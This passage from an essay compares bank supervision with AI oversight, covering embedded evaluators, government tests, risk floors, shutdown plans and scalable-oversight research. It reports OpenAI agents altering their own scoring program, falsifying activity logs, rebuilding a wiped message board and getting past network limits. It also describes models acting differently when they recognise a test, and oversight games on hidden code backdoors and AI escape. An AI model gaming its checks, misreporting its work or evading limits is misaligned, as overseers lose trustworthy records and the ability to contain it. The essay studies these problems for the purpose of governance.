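Some evidence from banking supports the third. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, predicted examiners' confidential ratings of American banking groups from 2005 to 2023, using earlier ratings, financial figures and market data. The predictions explained 70–80% of the variation, so most of what examiners concluded was already visible from outside. But the ratings differed more from the predictions when examiners had more private information, and less when examiners worked off site or were based more than 50 miles from the bank.

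Examiners therefore seem to learn something extra from being inside a bank, though a rating that differs from the predicted one is not necessarily more accurate. They could learn even more inside an AI company, because outsiders can learn a lot about a bank from its audited accounts and the price of its debt, while AI developers publish nothing comparable about the risks of their models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

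The fourth premise is the weakest for AI as things stand. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that bank supervisors have and Anthropic's evaluators would lack. First, the bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay. Second, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the next step in advance. Third, the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by blocking a dividend. An evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to publish is closer to an auditor than to a supervisor.

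Banks do fund some of their supervisors. The OCC, for example, depends on fees from the banks it oversees. Its protection is that a bank can't refuse to pay or hire someone else to do the OCC's job.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that firms in this role should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic accepts that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

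It is also unclear how freely employees can talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. American law protects bank employees who report violations to their regulator, but an evaluator working under a private contract cannot offer that protection.

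Embedded evaluators would have the modest job of checking whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to follow, as Amodei explains in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is close to the procedural checking that the Federal Reserve now wants its examiners to do less of. It would still be worth having, because Silicon Valley Bank hid a financial problem from itself by changing an assumption, and someone checking procedures could have caught it.

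Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the evaluators the missing powers by contract. All the companies would pay into one fund managed by an independent body. A concern would go to a named manager, then the board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The person at the top could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. The proposal has a precedent in banking. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them, and the legal powers came later.

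The claim that bank supervision has worked for a century is too generous. Its proponents mention Credit Suisse, whose supervisor in their view never used its strongest power. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also had secure pay, a set of escalating responses and the power to act, but they waited for more certainty. An AI supervisor would probably be even more reluctant to act, because stopping a large training run is very expensive for the company and the evidence of danger would usually be open to interpretation.

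### Tests that governments run

Testing by government institutes is the nearest equivalent in AI oversight to the Federal Reserve's own loss models. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, while the comparable American agency gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The British institute had early access to Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic at first restricted because the model was so good at hacking.

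AI oversight differs from bank supervision in legal powers as well as money. The Federal Reserve can order a bank to hand over records of every mortgage and credit card account. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the two American agencies he considers suitable for receiving reports of AI incidents can neither require those reports nor enforce anything. Most testing of AI models still takes place inside the companies that build them, as Kumari found in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

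The science of testing AI models is also weaker than that of measuring credit risk. A loan either defaults or does not, and supervisors have decades of defaults to learn from. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said the results are less accurate for several agents working together than for a single model.

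In the newspaper column *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposes stress tests for AI that resemble those for banks. Each company would have to show, in a scenario it had not seen beforehand, that its staff could override or shut down a system that had gained control of a power grid or a payment network. The Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios and now takes comments on drafts, though Hughes thinks it keeps them secret. The derivatives exercise in the review of the 2023 living wills is a better precedent, because the banks could not prepare for it.

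Hughes would also move senior examiners to a different company every three years, compared with the five-year limit for the OCC's lead examiner at a bank, because AI changes faster. This would reduce the risk that examiners grow too close to the company, but it would also remove them just as they were getting to know it. Silicon Valley Bank's change of examiners in 2021 was one reason for delays in its supervision. He writes that Congress has begun to consider this kind of supervision in a bipartisan bill, the Frontier Act.

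### What is law and what is a promise

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR describes the steps as voluntary, so a company that breaks its pledge faces embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

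Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. Laws in California and New York impose some duties on frontier developers, but they do not go as far as the federal framework Anthropic wants. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to report serious incidents.

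| Bank remedy | Nearest AI measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test on the Federal Reserve's own models | Testing by government institutes | In operation, mostly with the companies' agreement |
| Examiners inside banks | Embedded evaluators | Company pledges; supervision with legal powers is a proposal |
| Checks on a bank's own risk controls | Outside audits | Law in Illinois; voluntary under the White House accord |
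| Output floor | Standard ratings of how much harm a system could do | Proposal; EU law has a related threshold |
| Living wills | Shutdown and retirement plans | Proposal |

### A floor under the developers' own figures

Mehta wants something like the output floor for AI systems that developers use internally. His main measure, which he compares to risk-weighted assets (RWA), is a rough estimate of how much damage a system could do if it went wrong:

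compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1. A system with unrestricted tools and network access scores near 1 for autonomy, and reach measures how many users and other systems it could affect. Systems with higher results would face more testing, more independent audits and tighter restrictions on what they may do.

A developer has a reason to choose low ratings. Suppose a model took 100 units of compute and its developer rates it 0.4 for autonomy and 0.3 for reach, which gives 12. An outside assessor with a standard table might rate it 0.8 and 0.5, which gives 40. Mehta would have companies publish both figures and use the table to set a floor. If regulators set that floor at 72.5% of the table-based figure, as they do for banks, the developer would have to use at least 29.

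He would also count the hours experts had spent trying to break the model, weighted by their access. In his illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's inner workings counts as 1 and an hour through the ordinary public interface as 0.2. If the testers were equally independent, 300 hours with full access would therefore outweigh 1,000 through the public interface. An untested model would face tighter requirements, so a company could not benefit from failing to look for problems.

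All this copies the form of the bank rules, but bank regulators could use a long record of loan losses to set their standard weights. Nobody has a comparable record for autonomy or reach, and Mehta admits that his measures are estimates built on other estimates. He expects pilot exercises to improve them. Until then, a table could give a false sense of precision, as low fixed weights on highly rated mortgage securities did before 2008.

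The EU's simpler rule presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than a set amount of computing power, and the developer then has extra duties whatever its tests show. An outsider could at least check the amount of computing power. But like the leverage ratio, the threshold ignores risk, and if developers find ways to build dangerous capabilities with less computing power, their models will fall below it.

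### Plans for shutting a system down

Mehta's version of the living will is a plan, written in advance, for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Drawing one up should reveal which other systems depend on the model, much as living wills made banks list the computers and staff that each subsidiary relied on. Existing commitments are weak and have recently been weakened further. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy replaced earlier promises to pause with roadmaps and risk reports.

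Microsoft's AI division published a draft code in September 2026 that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, and Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of such rules but point out that they do not settle who decides to switch the system off. They want companies to name that person and to show that someone has used or tested the shutdown.

The incident at OpenAI is a reason to insist on the test. OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the evaluations restarting. A company can turn off running programs without removing whatever made the model behave that way, so a shutdown plan also needs conditions for restarting the model.

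Officials might not use a plan for shutting down an AI model. Swiss officials didn't use their resolution plan for Credit Suisse because they feared how depositors and markets would react. If hospitals and banks come to depend on a model, officials will have similar fears about shutting it down. A plan also can't stop people from using a model whose developer has released its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy.

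### Does AI have anything like capital?

Capital is banks' best protection against ignorance, because it covers a loss whether or not anyone understands what caused it. This works because the loss and the capital are both measured in money.

Some of the harm from AI would be financial too, such as the damage from the attack Amodei fears. Governments could make developers hold capital or buy insurance against it, with nuclear power as a model. American reactor operators must carry private liability insurance, and if an accident's damage exceeded that cover, they would all have to pay into a common pool, much like a clearing house's default fund. But insurers price a risk from past claims, and AI disasters have produced hardly any. Compensation also can't undo deaths or a permanent loss of control over a system.

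Mehta calls his requirements "safety buffers", but he acknowledges that AI has no full equivalent of capital. The buffers are mainly extra testing and audits, which help people understand a system, and restrictions such as cutting it off from the network, which limit what it can do. Neither covers the losses from a mistake, as capital can. He also notes that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to stop a run, but nobody has a comparable way to stop a misbehaving system that has already spread.

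### A test that its subject can recognise

When banks gamed the stress test with macro hedges, people planned the trades, examiners could find them in the books, and the loans themselves performed no differently on the day of the test.

An AI model might behave better when it recognises a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

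An AI model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so a good result is weaker evidence that it will behave safely in ordinary use. A Federal Reserve stress test can also give a wrong result, because the scenario is unrealistic or the loss model is poor, but the Fed's staff can examine both. Measuring an AI model's behaviour in the test more accurately will not help if the model has recognised the test. Evaluators would need to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use or watch ordinary use instead. The need to watch ordinary use is one of the better reasons for having evaluators inside a company.

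They would also need records they can trust. In the July incident, the agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs, so Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that the system monitoring an agent write the log, without the agent's involvement. Repo data are more reliable than most for a related reason, since both sides of each loan keep a record.

Bank supervisors are starting to face the problem of AI oversight in their own work. American guidance from 2011 calls for banks to have independent staff challenge their models and compare the predictions with what happened. This approach suits a model that estimates defaults but is harder to apply to an agent that works unattended for hours. JPMorgan planned to introduce such agents in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in May that supervisors should assess whether their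 guidance is "fit for the future".

### When the overseer is less capable than the system

A bank examiner may have less data and less time than a bank's traders but is roughly as intelligent as they are. AI systems, however, may become more intelligent than the people overseeing them. Some researchers hope to address this by having trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how well this works as the gap between the two grows.

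They set AI models against each other in four games. One side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. From the results they gave every model two ratings for each game, one as attacker and one as overseer, on the Elo scale that chess players use. On that scale

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. An attacker with a lead of 400 points leaves the overseer with 1 in 11, or 9%.

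The four researchers, all at MIT, then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. In their simplified account, a model below some level of general ability cannot play a game at all, above it skill rises in a straight line, and at some point further ability stops helping. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of it in general ability:

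| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one impostor in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play about a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but this is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. Success rates fall further as the capability gap grows.

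These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. In one of the paper's examples, the strongest system is 500 points ahead in general ability and has a 300-point advantage in the game. The formula gives a direct overseer a 15% chance of success. With one model in between, each step has a 43% chance, and both succeed 18% of the time. With two in between, the overall chance falls to 16%. Intermediate steps help far more when the game favours the overseer, and in some of the cases the paper calculates, they raise the chance from about 5% to about 95%.

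How ability affected skill depended on the game. In Debate, more able judges did better, but more able debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than overseers did. Stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

The percentages are not forecasts for real AI systems, because the researchers told the models to act deceptively, the games were simple, and a Chatbot Arena score is an imperfect measure of ability. The 10% estimate for Backdoor Code looks especially uncertain. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate presumably depends on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested.

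The success of oversight depends on the task as well as the capability gap, so an overseer can beat a more capable opponent at a task that favours the overseer. Bank supervision also includes tasks of this kind, such as noticing that JPMorgan's risk figure had suddenly halved.

### What a limit would have to do

If understanding is so hard to get, AI overseers could concentrate on limits, the part of the bank reforms that depended on it least. Just as a supervisor can apply the output floor without judging a bank's loans, an official can require that an AI agent have no internet access without knowing what the agent is trying to do.

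This is a good argument, but it needs a limit that someone outside the company can check. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes the comparison with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and the later missile treaties capped something that satellites could count. Amodei suggests a similar cap on how fast AI systems improve themselves, but from outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

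The limit also has to hold against the AI system it restricts. Bank rules such as capital requirements had to hold against bankers looking for ways around them, but never against the loans themselves. OpenAI's agents got past the limits it had put on their network access. Whether a barrier will hold depends on how good the system is at finding holes in it, so the gap in ability that Engels and colleagues measured matters here as well.

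Even so, testing a barrier is easier than testing a model's intentions. Experts can attack the barrier themselves, or have a capable model attack it, without waiting to find out whether a model would attack it in real use. They may still miss a hole that a stronger model could find. Clearing houses can't be certain that margin will cover losses either. When Nasdaq Clearing's deposits proved too small, its members' shared fund covered the loss, but an AI developer would have no similar backup.

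So an AI limit has to be in place and working before the harm happens, which requires wider safety margins than banks need. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it, along with a rule on which checks must finish before the next large step. OpenAI took two months to understand its agents' traffic, which is a short time by the standards of bank supervision. The European Central Bank spent five years reviewing banks' internal models. AI capabilities can change within weeks or a few months, so a review that long would end long after the company had replaced the model.

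The simplest limits withhold something a system would need in order to do harm, such as a network connection or the authority to make payments. People can inspect these limits without understanding the model. But the limits make the product less useful, and the companies competing to sell AI agents are mostly selling the ability to act without supervision.
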